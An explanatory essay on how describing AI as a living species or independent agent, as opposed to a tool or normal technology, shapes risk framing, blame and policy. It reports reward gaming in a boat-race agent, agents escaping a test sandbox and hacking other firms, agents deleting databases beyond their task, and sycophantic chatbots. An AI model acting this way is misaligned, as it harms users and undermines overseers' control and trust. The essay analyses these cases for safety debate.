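# How seeing AI as alive or independent shapes the way its risks are framed

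## What people mean by a living or independent AI, and the two kinds of safety work

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machine-based systems that perform tasks for which people usually need intelligence, such as writing text, recognising images or planning a journey. The best-known systems today are chatbots, which answer questions in ordinary language, and AI agents, which carry out tasks such as opening files, sending messages, buying things and running programs. People disagree about what these systems are. Some, including experts, describe them as a new form of life, a species, or agents with aims of their own, while others describe them as tools or products.

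Some writers on AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from AI, suspect that the way AI is described affects how people respond to its risks. People who hear it described as a creature with a will may worry about what it wants, while those who hear it described as a tool may worry about who is using it. Those worries could then affect whom people blame, what researchers work on and what laws legislators write. This is plausible, but it combines several causal claims, and evidence for one does little to support the next. The terms used to describe AI also need defining, because people use most of them in more than one sense.

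### Four separate claims

"AI is alive" can mean that a system is biologically alive, that it feels, that it has a humanlike mind, or that it acts on its own. A speaker can accept any one of these claims and reject the other three.

Yeast is alive in that it feeds, grows and divides, but hardly anyone thinks it has feelings, a human-like mind or the ability to make choices. AI software runs on chips and has no metabolism. People who call it a form of life usually mean something looser than biological life, for instance that programs copy themselves, compete and change over generations.

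Sentience is the capacity to feel, for example pleasure or pain. A hypothetical program that suffered a little each time it sorted a list of numbers would be sentient, but it would not be an organism or have a humanlike mind, and it would do only what its user told it to do. Nobody knows whether any program can feel, but the example shows that one that could would not necessarily have the other three properties.

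A human-like mind is harder to define, because people judge it mostly from behaviour. A chatbot that works out why a friend is angry and drafts a tactful reply does something that people do with their minds, though it may feel nothing and does nothing more until the next question arrives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks for policymakers, lists "theory of mind", the ability to infer what people believe and want, among the capabilities that matter for safety. It defines that ability only by a system's outputs and their effects, and a footnote adds that the definition makes no assumption about whether the system is conscious or sentient. Some philosophers would object that nothing could have a mind like ours without feeling, so separating mind from feeling is more contested than the other separations. Attributing human traits to something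 that is not human is called anthropomorphism. A life-like system is one that seems to be alive, to feel or to have a mind, whether or not it does, and this appearance is what matters when studying public reactions.

Autonomy is the capacity to choose and pursue actions without step-by-step human direction. A share-trading program can buy and sell all day without anyone approving each trade, yet its owners don't think it is alive or that losses cause it pain. Autonomy comes in degrees, and AI agents have more of it than chatbots.

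Of the four, autonomy is most directly connected with danger. A system can delete a file or get around a shutdown command without having feelings. Sentience instead raises the question of what people would owe the system. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, treats these topics in separate sections, one on keeping AI safe as it approaches human intelligence and another on assessing whether an AI has moral status. Because a system could have one property without the other, experimenters can also vary them separately when they describe an AI system to volunteers.

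### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The philosopher Bostrom discusses autonomy in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how people could keep control of machines far more capable than themselves. Bostrom sorts such machines into four types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad and possibly very long-range aims in the world without asking for approval along the way. A tool is a system whose designers did not mean it to pursue goals.

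An AI doesn't need any minimum amount of power to count as a "sovereign", though the word suggests a ruler. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, points out that an AI that worked in an office and never took over the world would also be a sovereign. The guide proposes two scales that underlie the four types: how far a system acts on a set of preferences, and how much continuing say people have in what it does. A sovereign scores high on the first and low on the second. Neither scale depends on whether the system has feelings or is biological.

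Bostrom thought oracles, genies and sovereigns were more alike than they look. A sovereign built only to obey the commands its makers would have given a genie would behave like a genie, and an oracle could write step-by-step instructions for what a genie would have done. The types differ in the precautions people can take. People can seal an oracle off from the world and read its answers, but they can't do this with a system whose whole purpose is to act. Bostrom also thought a genie's stop command gives less protection than it seems to, because a genie that had come to treat its current command as its final goal would ignore the order to stop.

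The book does not rank sovereigns as simply the most dangerous type, because an oracle or a genie gives enormous power to its operator, who may be corrupt or foolish. A sovereign's makers could in principle build it so that no person or group had special influence over what it did. More autonomy can therefore reduce the danger from the operator while increasing the danger from the system itself. The same trade-off appears in the division of safety work.

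According to the reference entry *Tool AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term for this fourth type while criticising the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky agreed that agent-like general AI was dangerous but thought it unnecessary. He gave the example of Google Maps, which plots a route and shows it to the driver instead of driving the car. Yudkowsky replied that tool AI would raise similar difficulties of specification and safety. Bostrom worried that a sufficiently powerful search for solutions might itself produce dangerous plans, whatever its designers called it. Most people who call AI a tool, though, mean it in the simpler, everyday sense of an object that a person uses.

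Governments and technology companies also use "sovereign AI" in an unrelated sense, for AI that a nation owns or controls. Pablo's entry *Sovereign AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, uses Bostrom's sense, which concerns independent machines. A search for the phrase will turn up both meanings.

### Kinds of risk and kinds of safety work

By the late 2010s, analysts had come to sort AI risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described this habit and argued that it left something out. Misuse, in the narrow sense, is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, such as fraud using a faked voice. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, where a person did wrong or a system failed. The natural remedy is then to change the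 malicious user's motives or access, or to have a more careful or competent engineer build the system.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this kind of risk structural because it arises from the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use a technology, so replacing one engineer or user would not change it much. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became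 so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

Later schemes split "accident" further. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment generally means that a model pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend, but Shah and colleagues use the term only when the system knows that it is acting against the developer's intent. If it causes harm without knowing this, they call the event a mistake. Their overview describes the user as the adversary in misuse and the AI as the adversary in misalignment. A footnote loosens the test considerably by counting a bias that the model has merely learned as a form of "knowing". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities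 in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and doesn't require the AI to have knowledge or be an adversary. Even technical definitions therefore differ in how much of a mind they attribute to the machine.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the term to scenarios in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, excluding everyday cases of unwanted behaviour. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition, in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025)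 reviewed 130 works, found their definitions too varied to reconcile, and proposed three degrees. "Deviation" covers harm too small or too easily halted to count as a national emergency, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control means human extinction. If a survey asks about "loss of control" without specifying the degree, respondents could have very different fears in mind.

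Loss of control can occur without misalignment, for example if a person deliberately instructs a system to escape oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that as people grow attached to AI systems, some may try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons, a motive that bears directly on life-like AI. How common such people are, or will be, is very uncertain.

Two kinds of safety work correspond roughly to these risks. Model-behaviour work deals with what the model tends to do, and includes alignment training and tests for deception. Misuse work deals with what people do with a model, through refusals of harmful requests, limits on access and defences elsewhere in society. The two overlap in the DeepMind plan, which uses monitoring and access controls against both hostile users and an untrusted model. They can also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in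 *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think that alignment without this increase is possible in principle. A system that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to a user who wants to cause serious harm.

### Framing, and one accident described three ways

The standard definition of framing in communication research comes from *Framing* (Entman, 1993). To frame an issue is to select parts of it and make them more noticeable, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Entman's example is American news during the Cold War, in which reporters presented a civil war abroad as the problem and communist rebels as its cause, accused the rebels of atheistic aggression, and offered American support for the other side as the remedy. A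 frame need not contain all four parts, and its omissions can matter as much as its contents.

Suppose a small freight company pays for an AI agent to manage its office software. The office manager asks the agent to clear space on the server and, to save time, gives it an administrator's password. When the agent reaches a locked folder, it uses the password to open it and deletes everything inside, which turns out to be ten years of customer records and the only backups. The vendor had sold the agent without a confirmation step for large deletions. In testing, the developer of the underlying model had seen the model sometimes push past obstacles to finish a task.

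A headline such as "Rogue AI destroys company's records" presents the problem as a disobedient machine and the cause as the machine's goals. Moral judgement is awkward because "rogue" implies disloyalty, but nobody can fine or imprison a program. Blame therefore either stops at the AI or passes to the developer who failed to control it. The remedies this framing suggests are model-behaviour work and a reliable way to shut the agent down. The headline needs only the claim that the agent acted on its own, but its wording also implies a human-like mind.

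The vendor's lawyer instead blames the manager, who gave a powerful tool an administrator's password and went home. On this account, the manager was careless, and the company should train its staff, grant narrower permissions and keep its backups somewhere else. This is still not misuse, because the manager meant no harm. It would be misuse if the manager had been about to lose the job and had ordered the deletion out of spite. The remedies would then shift towards access limits and a model that refuses such orders.

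The freight company's lawyer sees the agent as a defective product. It failed during ordinary use because it lacked a safeguard that any buyer would expect. The vendor is to blame, and the remedy is compensation, a redesign and perhaps a recall.

All three accounts fit the facts, but they leave out structural causes of the sort Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind. For example, the vendor might have dropped the confirmation step because a rival's agent finished jobs faster and buyers compared the two on speed. That kind of cause calls for a rule that binds all vendors.

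Real cases of this kind exist. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, report that in April 2026 an agent doing a routine task at a company ran into a snag and ended up deleting the company's database with all its backups. They frame the event in yet another way, through King Midas and other tales of wishes granted to the letter. In their telling the cause is the gap between what people say and what they mean, the moral fault is hubris, and the remedy is for the public to claim a say in how AI develops, as it did with earlier technologies through laws, courts and unions. (Their genies are the ones from folklore, not Bostrom's type.)

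Wording alone can change what people choose. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the experimenters described a programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent of participants chose it over a gamble. Only 22 percent did when the same programme was described as letting 400 people die, although the outcomes were identical. The effect of wording is rarely so easy to isolate in descriptions of AI. "Rogue agent" and "defective product" make different claims about what happened, and an investigator might find more evidence for one than the other. If readers blame the machine more when a headline says "rogue agent", some of them may be drawing a sensible conclusion from what the editor told them.

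The suspicion is that stories about living or independent machines change what people believe about AI and which risks they fear. Those beliefs would then change whom people blame when something goes wrong. Blame would change how companies and researchers divide their effort between model-behaviour work and misuse work, and all of this would eventually change the law. Any of these steps could fail even if the others held. Entman warned about the first, noting that a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on its readers. Fear could also come first, leading people to describe AI as alive. Legislators may be responding to an actual deleted database, and would have done so whatever the headline called the agent.

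## The view of AI as new life or an independent agent

People compared machines with living things long before the electronic computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. Butler wrote that machines were improving much faster than animals or plants, and that people were making their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves. He predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine, though Butler was a satirist and may not have meant it seriously.

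Butler expected humanity's machine successors to be free of jealousy and greed. In *R.U.R.* (1920), the play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot", human qualities contribute to the robots' revolt. The robots, factory workers made of artificial flesh, kill nearly everyone after a scientist makes some of them more like people.

In the book *Life 3.0* (2017), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark defines life in a way that requires neither cells nor sensation, so a machine could count as alive. Tegmark sorts life by what it can change about itself. In a podcast interview for Ask Biologist, also titled *Life 3.0*, Tegmark explains that bacteria are Life 1.0 because they learn nothing during their lives. Humans are Life 2.0 because they can learn. Tegmark, a native Swedish speaker, compares learning English to installing a software module. Life 3.0 could also redesign its hardware.

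### Clark's "real and mysterious creature"

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and a former technology journalist, gave one of the best-known recent statements of this view in a speech in Berkeley, California, in October 2025. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, calls AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark recalls seeing creatures in a dark bedroom as a child, then switching on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark says, the creatures are still there when the light goes on. Clark adds that many people would rather believe AI is just a tool, and that some spend a great deal of money persuading others of this.

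Most of Clark's reasons concern AI's unpredictability. He thinks AI is closer to something grown than something made, because developers set up the starting conditions and get a result too complex for anyone to have designed. He also points to signs that a model is situationally aware, meaning that it recognises what it is and what circumstances it is in. He compares this to a hammer that comes off the production line and remarks that it is a hammer. These signs had increased sharply in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before.

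Clark's example of a goal gone wrong comes from a blog post that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, published in 2016, when Clark worked at OpenAI. It described an AI agent they had trained to play a boat racing game. The agent found a barrel worth many points in the middle of the course. It drove the boat through the barrel, bounced off some walls, caught fire and came round to hit the barrel again, never finishing the race. Clark sees no real difference between the boat and a chatbot trained to maximise some confusing measure of helpfulness. For example, when a friend of his announces plans during manic episodes to sell everything and leave the state, Clark tells him to get some sleep, but a chatbot of 2025 might have told him he was absolutely right.

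Someone at the conference asked whether Clark's argument depended on AI systems being self-aware or sentient. Clark answered that sentience is "not load-bearing at all", and he put this answer at the top of the published version. A system that acts as if it knows what it is has complicated inner workings that nobody can fully explain or predict. Clark finds that frightening whether the cause is real self-awareness or an odd kind of role-play, and his policy ideas are the same either way.

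He is less careful in the speech. AI systems had begun to contribute code to the tools used to build their successors, and Clark argues that because such a system is also "increasingly self-aware", it will eventually think for itself about how it wants to be designed. He adds that no system did this in 2025 and says only that he can't rule it out. The argument would still hold if he replaced "self-aware" with "able to model itself", which is a claim about capability. But he described a creature coming to life in the dark, so a listener could easily leave with a belief that Clark says he doesn't need.

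### Agents, competitors and a new species

The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026 that AI is an agent and "not just another tool" because it can make decisions, according to the transcript in dig.watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He said that a person holding a knife decides whether to cut salad or commit murder, but AI is a knife that can decide for itself. He added that AI can invent things, lie and manipulate.

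Harari used more biological language before he spoke at Davos. Taylor (2023) reported in *Fortune* that he saw AI as an "alien species" that could trigger humanity's extinction. At Davos he described AI systems as immigrants. He said there is "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything" and that AIs are obviously not persons because they have neither a body nor a mind. He also said that AI agents have shown they can acquire "the will to survive". If they have no mind, "will" can only describe their behavior, such as acting to avoid a shutdown.

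Harari's talk describes two dangers. He told the legend of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots. The mercenaries saw that the country was rich and weak and took it over, so the danger in that story is loss of control. But Harari also warned that AI immigrants would probably be loyal to a corporation or government in China or the United States. Such an AI would be under control, and the danger would come from the people giving it orders. Seeing AI as an agent therefore leaves open whether the risk lies in the AI's own plans or in those of the people it serves.

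Tegmark worries mainly about AI with its own goals. In July 2026, on the American news programme Democracy Now!, he discussed an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out onto the internet and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the transcript, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark says people should stop thinking of advanced AI as passive chatbots and see it as "an alien type of being" that can have and pursue its own goals. He asks listeners to picture a zoo and notice which species is in the cages.

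By Tegmark's own account, though, the agent spent four and a half days trying to accomplish a task it had been given, and broke out because that seemed the best way to do it. The evaluation group METR, which investigated in August 2026, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. So the aim came from OpenAI's test, much as the boat's aim came from the game's scoring, and the agents supplied the method. "Goals of its own" can therefore mean either a purpose the system came up with or a harmful route to a purpose that people gave it. The incident is much better evidence of the second.

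In October 2026 Tegmark told the science communicator Brian Keating why he calls superintelligent AI a new species. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), Tegmark defines a species as something that can preserve its complexity and copy itself, and AI can plainly be copied. Robots smarter than people could also clear land and build factories to make more robots. Tegmark doesn't expect them to hate anyone. People keep horses because they are useful or pleasant, and destroy ants that get in the way. If robots decided to cover California with data centres and people tried to save their houses, the robots might treat the people as an obstacle.

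Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, makes a similar argument without appealing to biology. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2025 that building machines much smarter than people, with goals of preserving themselves, would be like creating a competitor to humanity. Such a competitor wouldn't need feelings, just as companies compete without having them. It would only need aims that conflict with ours and the ability to pursue them.

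### The biological case

William Haseltine, a biologist and former professor at Harvard Medical School, thinks AI systems are already alive in the literal sense. In *A New Form Of Life*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Haseltine (2026) counts anything as alive if it has four properties: reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy from the environment. His definition does not require carbon, cells, a nervous system or pain.

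Haseltine's main example is a virus. A chemist can assemble a virus's genetic material from ordinary chemicals. The resulting strand does nothing by itself, but inside a cell it directs the cell's machinery to copy it. The copies contain errors, and the more successful variants persist. Haseltine uses this example to answer the objection that AI can't be alive because it depends on hardware and electricity that people provide. He argues that viruses depend on cells and people depend on the Earth's atmosphere, so depending on an environment doesn't rule out being alive.

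The reply is sound but limited. A critic could still object that engineers do the copying and choosing, while nobody directs the selection of viruses. Haseltine could answer that farmers have chosen which wheat to sow for thousands of years, and wheat is alive.

The larger difficulty is that scientists have no universally agreed definition of life, as Scientific American's *Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create ‘Artificial Life’ Evolve, Too?* notes. The New Atlantis' *AI Will Seem to Be Alive* quotes the editors of the journal *Artificial Life*, who conceded on its thirtieth anniversary that even they had not settled which phenomena should count as living. Haseltine's conclusion follows from his definition, but a biologist whose definition requires metabolism or cells will reject it, even if the two agree on every fact about AI.

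Other biological accounts make AI look less independent. The astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker, in *AI Is Life*, treats technology as life because it belongs to a lineage that living things produced, so it hardly matters whether any single machine is alive. The evolutionary biologists Michael Hochberg and Paul Rainey go further, proposing that humans and AI may come to depend on each other so heavily that natural selection acts on the pair as a unit. Their proposal, summarised in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), does not treat AI as a rival to humans.

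Haseltine's four properties also leave open whether AI is dangerous, since both yeast and smallpox have them. In an earlier article, *How Agentic AI Is Challenging the Boundaries of Life, Intelligence and Innovation*, Haseltine discusses whether AI agents are "alive" and calls for transparent operation, clear accountability and continuing collaboration between people and machines. Someone who saw the agents as ordinary medical software could call for the same things.

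### Suleyman's digital species

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, has described AI as if it were alive and has also warned about the effects of doing so. In a TED talk in April 2024, he proposed thinking of AI as something like a new digital species. He said people shouldn't take the comparison too literally, and recommended it partly because it would focus attention on risks and the limits people should set.

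By August 2025 Suleyman worried that people would take AI's resemblance to a person too literally. His essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* described "seemingly conscious AI", a system that shows all the outward signs of consciousness and so persuades people that it has an inner life. He saw no evidence that existing systems were conscious, but he expected many people to believe they were and to campaign for AI welfare, rights and even citizenship. He therefore argued that developers should avoid building systems that claim to have feelings or a self.

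Suleyman offered the species comparison as a metaphor for what AI can do, and later warned about what people infer from how it talks. These positions don't contradict each other, but they are in tension, because calling AI a species gives people one more reason to suppose that it is conscious.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth shares the later worry. His *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation, and that building AI that even seems conscious is a bad idea. Seth and Haseltine use "life" in different senses. If it means four abstract properties that a data centre can have, Seth's link between life and consciousness doesn't carry over to AI.

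### From "grown" to work on the model's behaviour

Clark's word "grown" supports an argument for studying how models behave. Developers write a training program and choose the data, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds, so an engineer can't read the program and know what the finished model will do. Clark says that developers grow each larger system first and then test it to find out. The same contrast appears in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast episode with Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation. The episode discusses entities that are "grown" rather than "crafted" and the "alien drives" that training may give them.

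This first step depends on an opaque method of production and has little to do with whether the model is alive. Farmers can forecast a wheat harvest fairly well without knowing what each gene does, while engineers who write large conventional programs line by line still meet failures they didn't foresee. The fact that a model is "grown" is a reason to suspect it will surprise its developers, but testing is needed to find out how often and how badly.

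On this view, a system has a goal if it keeps working towards a result and finds another way when something blocks it. The boat had a goal in this sense, and so does a chess program, though neither has to want anything the way a hungry animal wants food.

Some bad behaviour doesn't require even that much. The issue of Clark's newsletter that carried the speech also covered a study of flattery, in which Stanford and Carnegie Mellon researchers found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody. Participants rated the flattering answers about 9 percent higher in quality, so developers who train models on answers that people like may get flattery that nobody intended.

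If a system works around obstacles and its makers can't fully predict what it will do, it may cause harm that no user asked for. Restricting users would not address the source of that harm, so someone has to study the model itself, before release and while people are using it, and retrain or restrain it where necessary. This reasoning applies even if the system has no inner life.

If AI is alive in Haseltine's sense, that could strengthen the argument in one place. Where variants compete, those that are good at persisting and spreading become more common, whatever their makers intended. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among companies and armed forces could favour selfish AI systems in this way. Selection is an extra reason to expect unwanted goals, but it depends on competition, and a person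 could accept the whole argument while refusing to call the systems alive.

If a model could suffer, retraining it or shutting it down might harm it. That would matter when choosing how to control the model, but it wouldn't be a reason to think the model is dangerous.

The chain also gives no support for spending less on preventing misuse. Its first step strengthens the case for that work, because a developer who can't predict what a model can do can't be sure what help it would give a terrorist. Clark evidently sees no conflict between calling AI a creature and worrying about bioweapons. In the same issue of his newsletter, he reported on a team from Microsoft and several other organisations that had used freely available AI tools to design 76,080 variants of 72 dangerous proteins. The team made none of them in a laboratory, but ran the designs through the software that DNA suppliers use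 to screen orders. The software missed some of them, even after its makers had patched it. Clark called for heavier investment in screening and, eventually, for a very large AI model under somebody's deliberate control to check the sequences. One newsletter is weak evidence about how the field divides its effort.

### The same premise, different remedies

Clark mainly proposes transparency. He wants AI companies to listen to the public's fears and the public to force the companies to release information about them. He thinks people who worry about jobs should demand economic data, and those who worry about children's safety or mental health should demand monitoring of the companies' platforms. Only the fear of misaligned systems is about a creature with goals, and he wants people who have that fear to demand details of the misalignment.

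Tegmark would forbid some of what Clark's company is trying to build. He wants controllable tools instead of superintelligence, and on Democracy Now! he called for a red line against recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a more capable successor without human help. TheBlaze, a conservative American outlet, reports that he drew a comparison with human cloning, which is technically possible but which the world has chosen not to pursue. For AI that does not cross the red line, he wants companies to have to meet safety standards before they release a product, as restaurants and drug makers must. When he spoke, he said, a company could still legally release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds, an AI that can make bioweapons for terrorists, or superintelligent robots that nobody knows how to control. Inspectors applying his standards would therefore check how people could misuse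 an AI as well as how the AI itself behaves.

The preference for tools stems from doubt about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others, distinguishes control from agreement. Employees may disagree with a chief executive about politics and much else, and still do as they are told. He personally believes that a true superintelligence would not stay under even this kind of control. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agrees. In The Great Simplification's *Ep 233*, he calls controllable superintelligence a misguided goal, says that confining a system only gains time, and recommends narrow AI tools for specific problems. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky call for an international halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

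People who hold this position think that work on the behaviour of the most advanced models is not enough, and that it may even be harmful if it encourages companies to continue. The view of AI as an independent agent can therefore be a reason to oppose alignment research as well as to support it.

Bengio wants developers to build a different kind of system. *Next Phase of Intelligence*, dig.watch's record of a 2026 Davos panel, describes him as working on "scientist AI" and as the founder of LawZero, a nonprofit devoted to reliable and safe AI. Bengio and colleagues set out the idea in a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. A scientist AI would explain observations and answer questions, with an estimate of its own uncertainty, but would not act in the world. It resembles Bostrom's oracle. The paper argues that unchecked AI agency creates risks ranging from misuse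 by malicious people to irreversible loss of human control, so Bengio and colleagues expect less agency to help with both.

Comparing AI to living things can also shift attention from single models to groups of them. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) liken AI to earlier transitions in the history of life, such as the arrival of many-celled organisms. They expect general intelligence to come from societies of agents, and they want to orchestrate and govern a network of agents and people. Testing one model at a time would not be enough for that. At Davos, Harari instead called on leaders to decide soon whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, before other countries settled the matter for them.

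People who disagree about what AI is can still agree on what to do. *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark* (Etzioni, 2026) describes a debate in which Tegmark and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disagreed about the OpenAI breakout. Tegmark saw a rogue AI and Etzioni saw human error, but they agreed that companies can't be left to regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

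### The charge of self-interest

Within days of Clark's speech, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused him on X of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when a company bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks was suggesting that Anthropic frightens the public into demanding rules that a rich company can afford and smaller rivals can't. Critics have continued to make this charge. Some, cited in InternetUA's report on Tegmark, say that corporations use apocalyptic rhetoric to lobby for strict rules that would block cheaper open models and hold back competitors. In *The death of humanity*, published in *Fortune*, the entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026) says that everyone selling the story of the predicted catastrophe "is selling you something".

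Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, rejected the accusation of bad faith. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, had long experience of corporate spin and judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He saw a real disagreement about the technology. Sacks thought the alarming predictions had failed and AI was improving gradually in a competitive market, which is close to the view of AI as an ordinary technology. Clark thought AI might learn to improve itself and it was too early to relax. Albergotti also called the accusation a convenient line for people in the White House and at rival companies who want AI to develop faster. His judgment that Clark and Amodei are sincere is one journalist's impression, but Clark's fears predate Anthropic by years, since he was writing about the boat in 2016.

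Sincerity doesn't answer the charge, because a sincere person can still profit from raising alarm. The safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried and thinks this makes the company hypocritical. In his view, it benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can work on, and by building AI anyway it makes building AI seem acceptable to everyone else. Shapira and Sacks want opposite policies, but both object that alarm about AI serves a company that sells it. They could cite Clark's speech, in which he said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" and urged his listeners to have policy ideas ready for one.

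Amodei answered the commercial part of the accusation in a public statement later that month. He wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the Californian transparency law the company had supported exempted developers with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption is a reasonable answer to the claim that this law would crush small rivals, but it doesn't show what a stricter law would do or whether a reputation for caution helps Anthropic win customers.

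The charge fits some holders of the view better than others. Harari, Haseltine, Tegmark and Bengio don't run companies that sell frontier models, though they have books to sell or nonprofit organisations to fund. Suleyman leads AI work at a company that sells it, but in 2025 he was telling people not to think of AI as conscious. A speaker's motive also doesn't settle whether a model will do something its developers failed to predict. Clark's policy ideas rest on the claim that it will, and outsiders can test that claim if companies give them access.

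## The view of AI as a tool or an ordinary technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, has become the best-known alternative to seeing AI as a creature. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. The essay objects to both utopian and dystopian writers who treat AI as "akin to a separate species". Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough. Eighteen months later, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) presented whether AI is a new species or something more normal as the central question in America's debates over AI.

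Narayanan and Kapoor class AI as a "normal" technology, along with electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Their thesis has three parts: a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a recommendation about how to treat AI. They and their critics have argued mostly about the prediction.

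### From capability to power

The prediction is based on the delay between inventing a method and getting people to use it. Companies have to turn a new model into products, and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much from those products. Electricity took nearly 40 years from Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines. Fields where mistakes can do serious harm adopt new technology even more slowly. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis.

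Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument would hold however fast the methods improved, so rapid progress in the laboratory doesn't refute it by itself. The journalist Derek Thompson thought it still fitted the economy a year later. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he noted that American unemployment was under 5 percent three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, and that employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable.

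In the essay's account of AI risk, more capable systems may gain more power, and more power may lead to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they think people can prevent the first step by making sure that a capable system never gets much power. Those who expect superintelligence think this is hopeless, so they concentrate on alignment, hoping to make a powerful system harmless.

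Most of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor recommend come from ordinary engineering. Operators can give a program access only to what it needs ("least privilege"), make its actions reversible, monitor it, and install a circuit breaker that stops it when something goes wrong. The imaginary freight company fell short on the first two when it gave its agent an administrator's password and let it make large deletions without confirmation.

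Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the species comparison is unhelpful because it places animals, people and AI on a single scale of intelligence and leads readers to imagine AI far above us. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their tools and knowledge make them enormously more powerful. AI adds to that power. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think the fair comparison is between AI and people using AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI comes out ahead.

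*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the main reply to the essay, comes from AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. It answers the essay's point about intelligence by citing a spoof paper that uses similar reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size has no single definition either, and whether a long thin snake is larger than a person depends on the measure used, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The example shows that a vague concept can support a comparison, but it gives no reason to expect AI to surpass human intelligence as clearly as a jumbo jet surpasses a person in size.

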